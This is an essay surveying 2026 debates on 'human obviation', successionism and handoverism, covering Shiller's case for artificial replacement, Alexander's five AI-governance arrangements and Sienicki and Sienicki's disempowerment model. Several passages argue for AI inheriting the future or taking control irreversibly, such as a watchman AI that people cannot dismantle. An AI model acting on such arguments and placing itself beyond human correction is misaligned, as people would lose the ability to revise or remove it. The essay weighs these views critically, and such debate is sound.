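# Whether a future in which humans are no longer the main actors is desirable

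## What it would mean for humans to stop being the main actors

Humans are now the main actors in their civilisation because their decisions and work largely determine what it does and becomes. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. If they succeed, humans could lose this role without anyone dying or losing a home. Farms, laboratories and ministries would keep working, perhaps better than before, and people would live with the results but have had little part in producing them. Engineers, philosophers and politicians disagree sharply about whether that future would be good.

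The condition can be called "human obviation", which is a descriptive label and not an established term. It means that humans become unnecessary as actors, whether or not they survive and prosper. The definition concerns humanity as a whole. Another person can already replace any single baker or judge, but under obviation no person would have to do either job. People would not necessarily lose their abilities or be forbidden to use them. They could go on baking and judging for as long as they liked, but little would depend on it.

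### Four ways of being needed

Most discussion concerns the production and distribution of goods and services. An electrician of forty-five might live in a town where machines wire, inspect and repair the houses. A monthly payment covers his rent, food and travel, and one winter he rewires his own kitchen because he enjoys the work. If every electrician stopped working, no lights would go out. His payment no longer depends on anything he could withhold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sketched one economy of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Mills (2026) recounts in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, AI systems in that economy would distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values.

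Whether humans are needed for discovery is a separate question. In November 2024, Amodei suggested that AI systems could become the principal investigators who lead research groups and direct humans or other AI systems. That would be a halfway stage. Later, AI systems might not need human assistants either. An immunologist might then learn from a morning summary that a cure exists for the disease she trained to study. She could spend a happy year working out why it works, but her findings would be new only to her.

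Humans could also stop being the main actors in government. In one version, elections still take place with respectable turnout, and parliament still sits. AI systems draft the budgets and treaties its members receive, along with forecasts that have come true for twenty years. The members have stopped making amendments because every one they made turned out to be a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn of this sort of case in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. In a more extreme version, there is no parliament.

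The loss people find hardest to picture is no longer being needed by one another. A twelve-year-old girl who is stuck on fractions and has quarrelled with her best friend might turn to an AI tutor, which patiently explains the fractions and talks her through the quarrel at midnight with more tact than her father has ever managed. She and her father love each other, but she does not take her troubles to him, and she will not have to nurse him when he grows old and ill. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, complained that she had heard almost no satisfying answers about how people might remain useful to one another. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she added that even human relationships seemed uncertain in the futures that AI developers described to her as good.

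People can suffer one of these losses without the others, and history offers partial examples. The landed aristocrats of eighteenth-century Europe governed while doing little productive work, and the serfs who grew the food on the eastern estates had no part in government. Most people alive today contribute nothing to science and do not miss it, although some take pride in belonging to a species that does it. A frail grandmother may produce, discover and govern nothing and still have a grandchild who needs her in particular. A future society could leave all its manufacturing to machines and keep its laws in human hands, or give up governing while human carers still sat with the dying. But one loss may still lead to another, since a state that needs neither its citizens' labour nor their taxes has one less reason to listen to them.

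### Neither extinction nor conquest

Much of the public argument about advanced AI has concerned survival, but obviation raises a different issue. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that debates often run together. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive, but their societies permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain numerous and materially prosperous. They therefore describe the state of the world by three separate quantities (biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency) rather than a single scale of damage.

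Disempowerment and obviation can occur together, but either can occur without the other. The owner of a firm that runs itself is unnecessary to the firm but still controls it. A dictatorship may need all of its miners and still give them no say. Humans might therefore become unnecessary and keep real authority over the machines, at least for a time, though how long that authority would last is an empirical question.

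Humans could also be disempowered without a violent takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process in which institutions transfer important decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the bodies through which people contest decisions and revise objectives. If people also lose the means of restoring those bodies, the loss becomes permanent. This process doesn't require any machine to be hostile, or even conscious.

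The paper classes human extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. It concedes that anyone who thinks a successor could carry those prospects forward would have to revise that classification. A few people see machines as such a successor. For everyone else, the argument about obviation begins with futures in which humans are not killed.

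Three things can still vary at that point, and judging obviation without considering them means treating several different futures as one.

**Whether people choose it.** Choice comes in degrees. The public has more say in a referendum held after years of debate than in a company's decision to release a product. Individual choices can also add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Mills reports that supporters of giving AI more authority point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars have fewer accidents than people do, people have good reason to give up most or all of their driving. Every motorist might freely accept this, and a country might end up without drivers even though no one had ever asked its people whether they wanted that. Teslo raises the same problem for government, asking where the consent of most of humanity would come in.

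**Whether people can undo it.** Boards dismiss managers, and patients change doctors. Ordinary delegation of this kind leaves the power to revise the arrangement where it was. To mark the difference, Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities. The first, *H*(*t*), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence humans have at time *t*. The second is a conditional probability,

*Q* = P(humans keep or regain meaningful agency | *F*),

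where *F* is some specified process, such as the gradual automation of government. A country under temporary receivership has a low *H* and may have a high *Q*. A country whose ministers still decide everything, but whose civil service is forgetting how to work without its software, could have a high *H* and a low *Q*. Neither quantity has an agreed method of measurement, and *H* is conceptual shorthand. The distinction is useful all the same, because it blocks an easy slide from "people have little influence now" to "people have lost it for good". The second claim needs an account of why restoration would stay out of reach, and a long interruption does not supply one. Writers on the long-term future call a state of affairs that later generations cannot undo a *lock-in*.

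One generation might vote to let machines govern for ten years, keeping trained officials in reserve. Another might live comfortably under machines it was never consulted about, with no way to take back control. Their situations are very different, but their daily lives might be indistinguishable. Whether both generations live equally well depends on what living well consists of, and philosophers disagree about that.

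### What could make such a future good or bad

Something has *instrumental value* when it is worth having for what it leads to, and *final value* when it is worth having for its own sake. Money is a standard example of the first and happiness of the second, while knowledge plausibly has both. The distinction matters here because superintelligence would remove one familiar reason for human effort, which is that the job won't get done otherwise. If surgery matters only because patients recover, there is nothing to regret when machines that heal more patients replace human surgeons. But if it is also good in itself for a person to master a difficult art on which someone's life depends, that good would be lost even though more patients recover.

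An activity can have instrumental value beyond its most obvious product. A people that governs itself clumsily may gain political skill and the habit of compromise, and it keeps some protection against a ruler who turns out worse than expected. Better budgets would not replace these benefits. Nor does final value have to outweigh everything else. Someone can think self-government good in itself and still trade some of it for an end to childhood leukaemia. According to Mills, Amodei wants to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI but also expects many cases in which people will want to stay in charge even though they decide worse. The second position makes sense only if being in charge has value apart from the quality of the decisions.

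*Agency* is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them with real effect. A person can lack any part of this. Someone whose tastes were shaped by a recommendation system may have no aims of her own, a prisoner has aims but cannot act on them, and a voter in the parliament described above can act, but the vote has no effect. Agency also exists at different scales. A woman may run her household, friendships and garden as she pleases while humanity as a whole has no influence over anything larger.

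Sienicki and Sienicki set a fairly modest standard for collective agency. People must be able, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they need not supervise every action or understand every component of the systems they rely on. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how this influence is spread among people, which matters a great deal because a world in which a dozen humans commanded all the machines would do well on a crude measure of human agency.

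Agency and well-being are also distinct, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s. People pursue causes that do them no good and sometimes ruin them. A loss of agency might therefore matter even if nobody's life went worse. Whether lives would go worse depends on one's theory of well-being. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted these theories into three groups that philosophers still use.

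*Hedonism* is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain, where "pleasure" covers every experience that feels good, from a hot bath to the satisfaction of finishing a proof. At first sight, a comfortable but powerless humanity does very well on this view, because powerlessness makes a life worse only to the extent that it hurts. It might hurt a great deal by causing boredom and humiliation, but a capable caretaker could treat both, and a strict hedonist has no objection in principle to the treatment.

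On *desire-satisfaction* theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out. Whether obviation is bad for someone then depends on what she wants. A man who wants grandchildren and a vegetable patch may lose nothing, but a woman who wants to cure a disease by her own work loses her chance if a machine cures it first. A wish that humanity should govern itself is harder to assess, because many versions of the theory count only desires about one's own life. Desires also adapt. Children who grow up with no prospect of shaping anything may never want to, and on the simplest version of the theory they are then no worse off than children who wanted influence and got it. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and had formed them freely, which indirectly makes agency matter again.

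*Objective-list* theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them, so whether this future would be good for people depends on what is on the list. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Most of these seem safe in a world of leisure, and even practical reasonableness, the ordering of one's life by one's own judgement, could survive in private. James Griffin's list in *Well-Being* (1986) includes enjoyment, understanding and deep personal relations, but also autonomy and accomplishment. People could have as much accomplishment as they like if climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach counts, but they would lose most of it if accomplishment requires doing something that would otherwise have remained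 undone.

All three families are accounts of what is good *for* someone. They don't rule out that a future could be worse without being worse for anyone. People seem to believe this is possible when they object to a kind master whose servants are content.

### Why the question is pressing

Of the four dimensions, discovery has the most direct recent evidence, which comes from AI research itself. This field is especially important because using AI to improve AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, could speed up progress everywhere else.

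On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in inference, the running of finished models. Two days later the evaluation group METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities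 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

OpenAI stressed in September that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. So machines are taking over the work of carrying out research well ahead of the choice of what to research. These figures don't measure how far governments or families have come to depend on AI. But they do suggest that it would be unwise to wait until humans are no longer the main actors before asking whether that is desirable, especially if some forms of the change cannot be undone.

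### How the dispute became public in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios covered it for general readers in *First look*. On 22 October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, lectured at Harvard against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson reported the lecture on 26 October in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

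The dispute got its name in the same season. "Handover" means deliberately giving AI lasting control over humanity's direction, and "handoverism" is the view that this is acceptable or best. The essayist Scott Alexander defended a version of it shortly before Teslo published her reply on 11 November. On 16 November, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word to a much larger audience, as Parekh (2026) recorded in *AI: 'Handoverism'* on 20 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published Ball's lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

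Mills's article on the quarrel among AI executives appeared on 25 November. It quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta opposing handover, and repeated Elon Musk's remark that humans would become "like pet Labradors". It also included a reply from an Anthropic spokesperson, who pointed to Amodei's many public remarks in favour of human control. Amodei rejected the charge within days. On 1 December *Time* published an opinion piece by Will Marshall, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), published on 4 December, collected the denials, including one from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The blogger Connor Williams responded to Amodei the next day in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026).

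## Machines as humanity's rightful successors

Successionism is the view that AI should inherit the future from humanity, even if humans disappear. It has few adherents, but some are prominent in AI research. Successionists think the world could be better if humans were no longer the main actors, and perhaps even if they no longer existed. They need not dislike people. They may think of the machines as descendants, and of humans as parents who should be glad when their children surpass them.

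### The argument for succession

The argument starts from the belief, which many people already hold about animals and imagined aliens, that a creature's moral standing depends on its capacities and not its biological classification.

1. What makes a future worth having is the minds in it and their qualities, such as joy, understanding, love and creativity. Membership of a particular species adds nothing.
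2. Machines could have these qualities to a higher degree than humans, and the same resources could sustain more of them.
3. A future of machines could therefore be much better than a future of humans.
4. People have strong reason to give later generations a much better world when the cost to themselves is fairly small, whoever those generations turn out to be.
5. People therefore have strong reason to let machines inherit the future, and holding them back would be wrong.

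The argument assumes that machines could be conscious, which many philosophers doubt. Even if machines could be, the inference from "this future would be better" to "we should bring it about" needs a defence. For example, a couple may agree that a third child would be happy and still decide not to have one.

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) begins with the principle, which most people accept, that it is wrong to secure a small benefit for ourselves by giving up a much larger one for future generations. Most people think a country would be wrong to burn coal for eighty years and leave later generations suffering in the heat, even if the policy makes none of those people worse off. Burning the coal changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people who later suffer would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so if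 their lives are worth living, the coal has not made them worse off.

Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should also accept a corresponding principle about benefits, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. It says that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if different individuals come to exist as a result. We normally treat harming someone as worse than failing to help him, because harm lowers a particular person's well-being. But a choice that determines who will exist doesn't raise or lower anyone's well-being, since it only selects between a better-off population and a worse-off one. Shiller therefore sees no good reason to condemn choosing the worse-off population while excusing a failure to choose the better-off one.

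Shiller then applies the principle to humans. Evolution shaped our bodies for survival, with little regard for happiness. We age and fall ill, we want things we cannot have, and we are often cruel. Designers of artificial minds could leave these traits out. Since land, energy and materials are finite, he concludes that once we can create beings with significantly better lives, and do it more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

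Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer biological children than the last, and the final humans would have artificial companions. He does not say that refusing would be wrong, since a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have the children they choose. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do, which is a weaker claim than the fifth step above.

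Shiller answers several objections. If some hardship makes a life more meaningful, designers could include the right amount, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had that amount. Medicine might improve humans instead, but repairing an old design is harder than creating a new one, and human bodies would still need farmland. If variety is valuable, artificial minds could vary more than human minds do. If the species itself has some value, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it.

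That last concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. If a few humans use almost no resources, the argument gives almost no reason to replace them, and how many count as "a few" depends on the size of the rest of the civilisation. Shiller was writing about the resources of one planet. In a machine civilisation that had spread across the galaxy, eight billion people on Earth would be a token number. On that scale, the argument might justify giving machines most of the universe, but it would hardly justify ending humanity.

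### From "Mind Children" to the "worthy successor"

Successionism is older than Shiller's paper, and its best-known advocates have mostly been technologists. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) foresaw a "postbiological" world. He described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but denied that this meant oblivion (quoted on organism.earth). He based his case on a forecast of machine progress. In the abstract of a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to give robots the senses and movement of reptiles within the decade, and robots that learned like mammals to follow over the next half century.

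A forecast cannot show that the outcome is good. Moravec's version is attractive because it compares machines to our children, and parents expect their children to outlive them and would be horrified by the alternative. But parents do not usually have to disappear to make room for their children.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in Shanghai in 2023. He urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world on an agreed plan, researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents gain resources and power over time. He said the successors might be AIs or augmented humans.

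The claim about intelligence and power is the weakest of the four, since the most intelligent people in a country seldom govern it. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen, not whether it would be good. Death is also inevitable, but that doesn't make murder harmless. Inevitability may still be a good reason to prepare for succession.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing business, approves of humanity being succeeded only by a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. A powerful machine with no inner life would not qualify, so Faggella can favour succession and still fear most of the ways it might come about. David Shapiro, who once held a similar view and has since rejected it, reports in *AI is not your tool or slave.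 It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella sees a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

These writers disagree about what succession requires of people. Moravec mainly predicts it, while Sutton predicts it and asks people to welcome it. Shiller recommends it but leaves room for people to refuse, and Faggella treats it as a duty once the successor is good enough. Only Shiller's conclusion requires human extinction. Moravec and Sutton leave open the possibility that some people will become part of what comes next.

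### Musk's "bootloader" and "The Silicon Man"

Successionist language reached a far larger audience in 2026, when Elon Musk posted on 5 October that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and prepares it for the main system. In August 2014, Musk had written that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without expressing that hope.

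Readers disagreed about what Musk meant. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the far future, collected several reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to be describing a successor species. IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), presented the post as a recasting of his old warning and noted that he still had concerns about AI safety. Some years earlier, Musk had told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI. If he still believed that, he may have seen spreading superintelligence as spreading a changed humanity.

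The post doesn't settle the dispute. A bootloader stops running once its work is done, but the computer doesn't have to delete it, so the metaphor fits both human extinction and comfortable irrelevance. Musk's attitude has clearly changed, however. In 2014 he hoped humanity would be more than a bootloader, and in 2026 he described that role as one in which humanity could succeed.

In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena in March 2026, Ginevra Lily Davis proposes that creating superintelligence may be the meaning of human life. She is referring to the kind of purpose that natural things can have without a designer, as a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts. She adds that a purpose alone would not be enough, and borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined humans discovering that aliens had bred them for food. Few people would find that explanation of why we are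 here consoling, because people want a meaning that is cosmic in scale, personal to them and good.

Davis thinks superintelligence could satisfy all three demands. Its effects might reach across the universe. It would also be personal, because developers train current models on trillions of fragments of human writing, including traces of almost anyone who has posted online. She calls its goodness the most tenuous part of the case, but she argues that being made of carbon gives humans no special access to moral truth, and that far greater minds might discover what is valuable where humans have failed. She asks readers to imagine aliens who arrive in 10,000 years and find only machines, and suggests that human life could still have had a point.

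Building superintelligence could be the largest effect humans ever have without being their purpose. A finch's beak has a purpose because earlier birds with such beaks cracked more nuts and left more offspring. But natural selection has no foresight, so no early human left more offspring because her remote descendants would one day make computer chips. Similarly, the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs cleared the way for large mammals, but that was not its purpose. Without the appeal to purpose, the case for machines as humanity's successors depends entirely on the machines being good, and if only machines remained, no human could correct a mistake about that.

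### Those who want humans transformed

Some people want something better to succeed biological humanity but do not want separate machines to replace it. Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides these people. Torres quotes a definition from the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote in Vox that successionists regard AI as our "rightful heir". That definition leaves out anyone who hopes to become the heir by merging with machines or having their brain copied to a computer.

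Moravec shows how close the two ideas are. "We can change ourselves, and we can also build new children," he told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University. Torres cites Sam Altman's interest in merging with machines and Dario Amodei's statement that digital human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. An earlier article, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), discusses the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

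The complaint about the label is fair, but Torres's further conclusion needs more support. Torres separates a "coexistence view", on which unmodified humans live alongside posthumans, from a "replacement view". Torres argues that coexistence would soon fail because ordinary humans would be useless and would take up resources. That is a prediction about how posthumans would behave. People often support elderly relatives and maintain old churches despite the expense and the lack of practical benefit, although both depend on the goodwill of whoever has the power. And even if the hope for coexistence is naive, someone who holds it does not thereby favour extinction. In the passage, Amodei describes digital minds as a possibility that carries risks, which is very different from wishing for human extinction.

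The distinction also affects which objections apply. A woman who replaces her failing neurons one at a time with artificial ones may still be the same person. If everyone did this, *Homo sapiens* might vanish without anyone being replaced by someone else. People who care about the species will object to this as much as to succession by machines, but those who care about particular people and their heirs may object much less.

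### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Shiller suspects that attachment to humanity is a bias, and compares it to favouring one's own sex or race. Peter Singer made this comparison famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he used the word "speciesism" for giving less weight to a creature's interests because of its species. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a founder of Google, had accused Musk of speciesism when Musk worried about what would happen to humans.

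The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the charge that favouring human beings is mere prejudice in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important to it. Things are important only to someone, and human beings are important to us. A man who pulls a stranger out of a river does not first estimate her intelligence or her capacity for joy. He has reason enough to save her because she is a human being, and Williams thought this reason did not have to be justified by a higher standard.

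Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A successionist would have to ask whether the aliens' calculation is correct, but Williams thought humans should instead ask themselves which side they are on. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, argued against successionism in 2025 on broadly similar grounds, starting from what humans care about.

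This reply challenges the first premise of the successionist argument. Even if qualities such as joy and understanding matter, it doesn't follow that nothing else does. A father who meets a cleverer and happier child than his own has no wish to exchange them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly argued that people have reason to keep a valuable object or institution even when something somewhat better could replace it.

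Singer objected to Williams's view in 2009, noting that people ask "which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right. If favoring one's own group needs no justification, a racist could claim that favoring his own race needs none.

The analogy with race holds where machines with minds already exist. If such a machine can suffer as a person does, ignoring its pain because it runs on silicon would be as arbitrary as ignoring a man's pain because of the color of his skin. Williams's argument does not justify doing so, since people can care more about their own kind and still owe a great deal to others.

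The comparison with racism fails in other places. Williams noticed that racists seldom stop at "he is black", and usually add a claim about intelligence or character. Those claims are false, and without them the racist has little justification to offer anyone else. Someone who prefers a human future can grant every claim about the machines' superior talents and keep her preference. This difference isn't decisive by itself, because a frank racist might also admit that he has no facts to support his view. More importantly, racism wrongs people who exist. The blissful machines in Shiller's argument do not exist, and if nobody builds them, nobody has been excluded. Shiller can still object that the world would contain less well-being without them, but that is a different complaint from discrimination.

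The demands also differ, because campaigners against racism asked for equal standing in a shared world and did not ask any race to have fewer children until none were left. Improving the world by replacing a population with one that has better traits has more in common with eugenics, as the title of Torres's 2025 article suggests, though Shiller's version would be voluntary, unlike many historical eugenics programmes.

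The speciesism charge is therefore a good reason to treat machine minds decently, but only a weak reason to create them and cede the main role to them. The charge would become much stronger if people built many such minds and then used force to keep them subordinate. This gives anyone who wants humans to remain the main actors a reason to be careful about building such minds at all.

### What present people would lose

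Shiller's principle applies only when the cost to people now alive is fairly small. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives reasons to think the cost would be large. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the people who go on living after one's own death. The philosopher John Danaher summarises Scheffler's two main thought experiments in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In one, you live a long and normal life but know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. In the other, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile and the present generation is the last.

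Scheffler expects that most people would be devastated in either case, and that many of their activities would seem pointless. A researcher might see little reason to begin work on a cancer treatment that will take sixty years. The infertility case is especially revealing because it involves no violence and no loss of anyone we know, so the things we value now apparently depend on there being later people, most of them strangers. Shiller's gradual extinction closely resembles the infertility case, except that people would have chosen it.

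Danaher accepts Scheffler's thesis but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that if the absence of strangers' descendants would distress us, genetic kinship cannot be what matters. He thinks it is enough that later beings live in roughly the way we do, care about similar things and carry on projects such as science and art. Artificial offspring could do this, and might do it for longer because disease would threaten them less. He concludes that creating such beings would make our own lives more meaningful, which is a reason to pursue it but not an overriding duty, and that people could go on having biological children.

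Scheffler's cases do not show which of these readings is right, because in both cases nobody comes afterwards. A better test would remove the humans and leave machines that love human poetry. A poet might then feel that her work had a future. The cancer researcher would not, because machines do not get cancer, and a grandmother who had hoped her family would continue might take no comfort in the machines. Reactions to this case would probably vary much more than reactions to universal infertility.

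Danaher's argument also limits the successors that could help to those that perceive the world much as we do and share much of our outlook on what matters. Davis hopes for minds that will see far beyond human ideas of goodness, but the further they depart from those ideas, the less they continue anything that people now care about.

### Why the idea spreads

In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why people would come to believe in successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. He argues that people who help build powerful AI and think it might end humanity are in a painful position. They can stop, persuade themselves that the danger is small, or adopt a story in which the end of humanity is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Stories that relieve the discomfort will tend to spread, whatever their merits. Davis's essay follows this pattern quite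 closely. She reads Musk's 2025 post as written by a man who had tried for over a decade to save the human future and given up, and then finds a sense of wonder in the same post.

Kulveit's explanation does not refute any of the five steps, because a comforting belief can still be true. But it makes the popularity of successionism among people who build AI poor evidence that the view is correct. Shiller directs the same suspicion at his opponents, since humans are attached to their own existence and so have an obvious motive to reject an argument that they should end it.

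## Entrusting the future to a benevolent AI

Someone can reject the whole case for succession and still want AI to run the world. Scott Alexander draws this distinction in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". As Parekh summarises it, successionists would have AI rule the Earth even at humanity's expense, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

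A mother who cares only about her children's lives could support handing control to an AI, because it might keep them safer and healthier than any human government would. The case for doing so therefore doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or whether preferring humans is a prejudice. But she would have to believe that an AI could be good enough for the job, and that people could find out whether it was.

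### Government as a service

One argument for handing control to an AI is that the state provides services, and services can be automated. Governments keep the peace, settle disputes, repair bridges and pay pensions. Few people feel less free because software calculates their pension, or miss the police officers who directed traffic before there were traffic lights. If an AI could run the pension office with fewer errors, keeping the clerks would mean more mistakes for pensioners so that the clerks could have a sense of purpose. The same reasoning applies to tax inspectors and judges, and eventually to ministers.

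Mills attributes a moral version of this argument to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others. On this view, if AI had clearly outperformed people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for humans to keep control. Amodei denies wanting AI to govern, but the argument deserves an answer whoever holds it.

One difficulty with treating a benevolent AI as a service is that the customer of a service decides what it should achieve and can replace the provider, as a householder can with a plumber. Elections and parliaments give citizens similar control over the state. Britain's parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, but the Treasury still sets the inflation target and parliament could repeal the law. An AI that also chose the goals would take over the customer's role as well as the provider's.

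A defender of handing control to an AI can reply that choosing goals is a service, and that people perform it badly. Most voters know little about most policies. A British MP represents some seventy thousand voters and has met few of them, whereas an AI might know in detail what each of them wanted. This reply is good if people want only policies that suit them, but much weaker if they also want to be able to change their minds and have the change take effect.

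### Alexander's five arrangements

Alexander describes five arrangements, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalist AI refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular principles of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and returned power to civilians within a few years each time. President Claude is named after Anthropic's AI model. Parliament of Angels alludes to James Madison's remark in 1788 that a government of angels would need no controls. A night-watchman state protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Robert Nozick defended it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

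The table shows what these political models imply when AI fills the role. The last row follows Alexander's own description of "God".

| Arrangement | What AI decides | What humans keep | Whether humans can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | When a government has broken the basic rules, and when to step in | Elections and ordinary politics within those rules | Possibly, if they can amend the rules; Turkish civilians eventually curbed the army |
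| President Claude | The daily running of government, including its response to emergencies | A legislature, courts and the power to fill the office | Yes, if the term ends and the AI leaves |
| Parliament of Angels | The laws, by debate and vote among several AIs | Private life, and perhaps a say in choosing the members | With difficulty, since the AIs would have to vote for repeal |
| Night Watchman | How to prevent violence and catastrophe | Almost all other decisions | Probably not, if the watchman can defeat every rival |
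| God | How to arrange the world, including its own direction | Whatever the AI leaves to them | Only if the AI agrees |

An illustration in Parekh's article places the five on a scale from human control today to God. A single scale can't show both how much an AI decides and how hard it is to remove, because these can vary separately. Limiting an AI's powers therefore does not ensure that people can take them back. A president with a four-year term would make far more decisions than a night watchman, but a watchman able to stop every government from building a dangerous AI could also stop people from dismantling the watchman. It might need that ability to do its job, since anyone planning an attack would try to disable it first.

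Teslo tentatively reads Alexander as favouring God. People would build a godlike AI, "determine to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Jack Despain Zhou, a critic who counts Alexander among his role models, likewise writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that Alexander would give this instruction only to an AI that was already benevolent.

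An aligned AI given this instruction might still take account of what people want. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI might conclude that self-government is good for people and give most decisions back to them. But people would then govern themselves by its permission, which those who value freedom from domination would still reject.

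An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that an AI told to obey people's present values might act on serious moral errors, because those values may contain them. Rather than AIs that lock in the beliefs of twenty-first-century humans, the essay favours AIs that "deeply and carefully philosophize" and then act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. The concern is reasonable, since slavery might still be legal if European governments in 1700 had built a machine to enforce their values for ever. The essay separates this preference from support for handing control to AIs, since someone could oppose any handover and still think that reflective AIs would be the best recipients if one took place.

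But a reflective AI would be harder to check. If it announced that some practice almost everyone accepts is gravely wrong, it might have discovered a moral truth, or its values might have become distorted. People who could reliably tell which had happened would have much less need of the AI's moral advice.

### The slower route in *AI 2040*

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes what the team thinks should happen instead. The announcement calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and presents it as a recommendation, though one the team considers plausible enough to aim for. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list and a positive vision.

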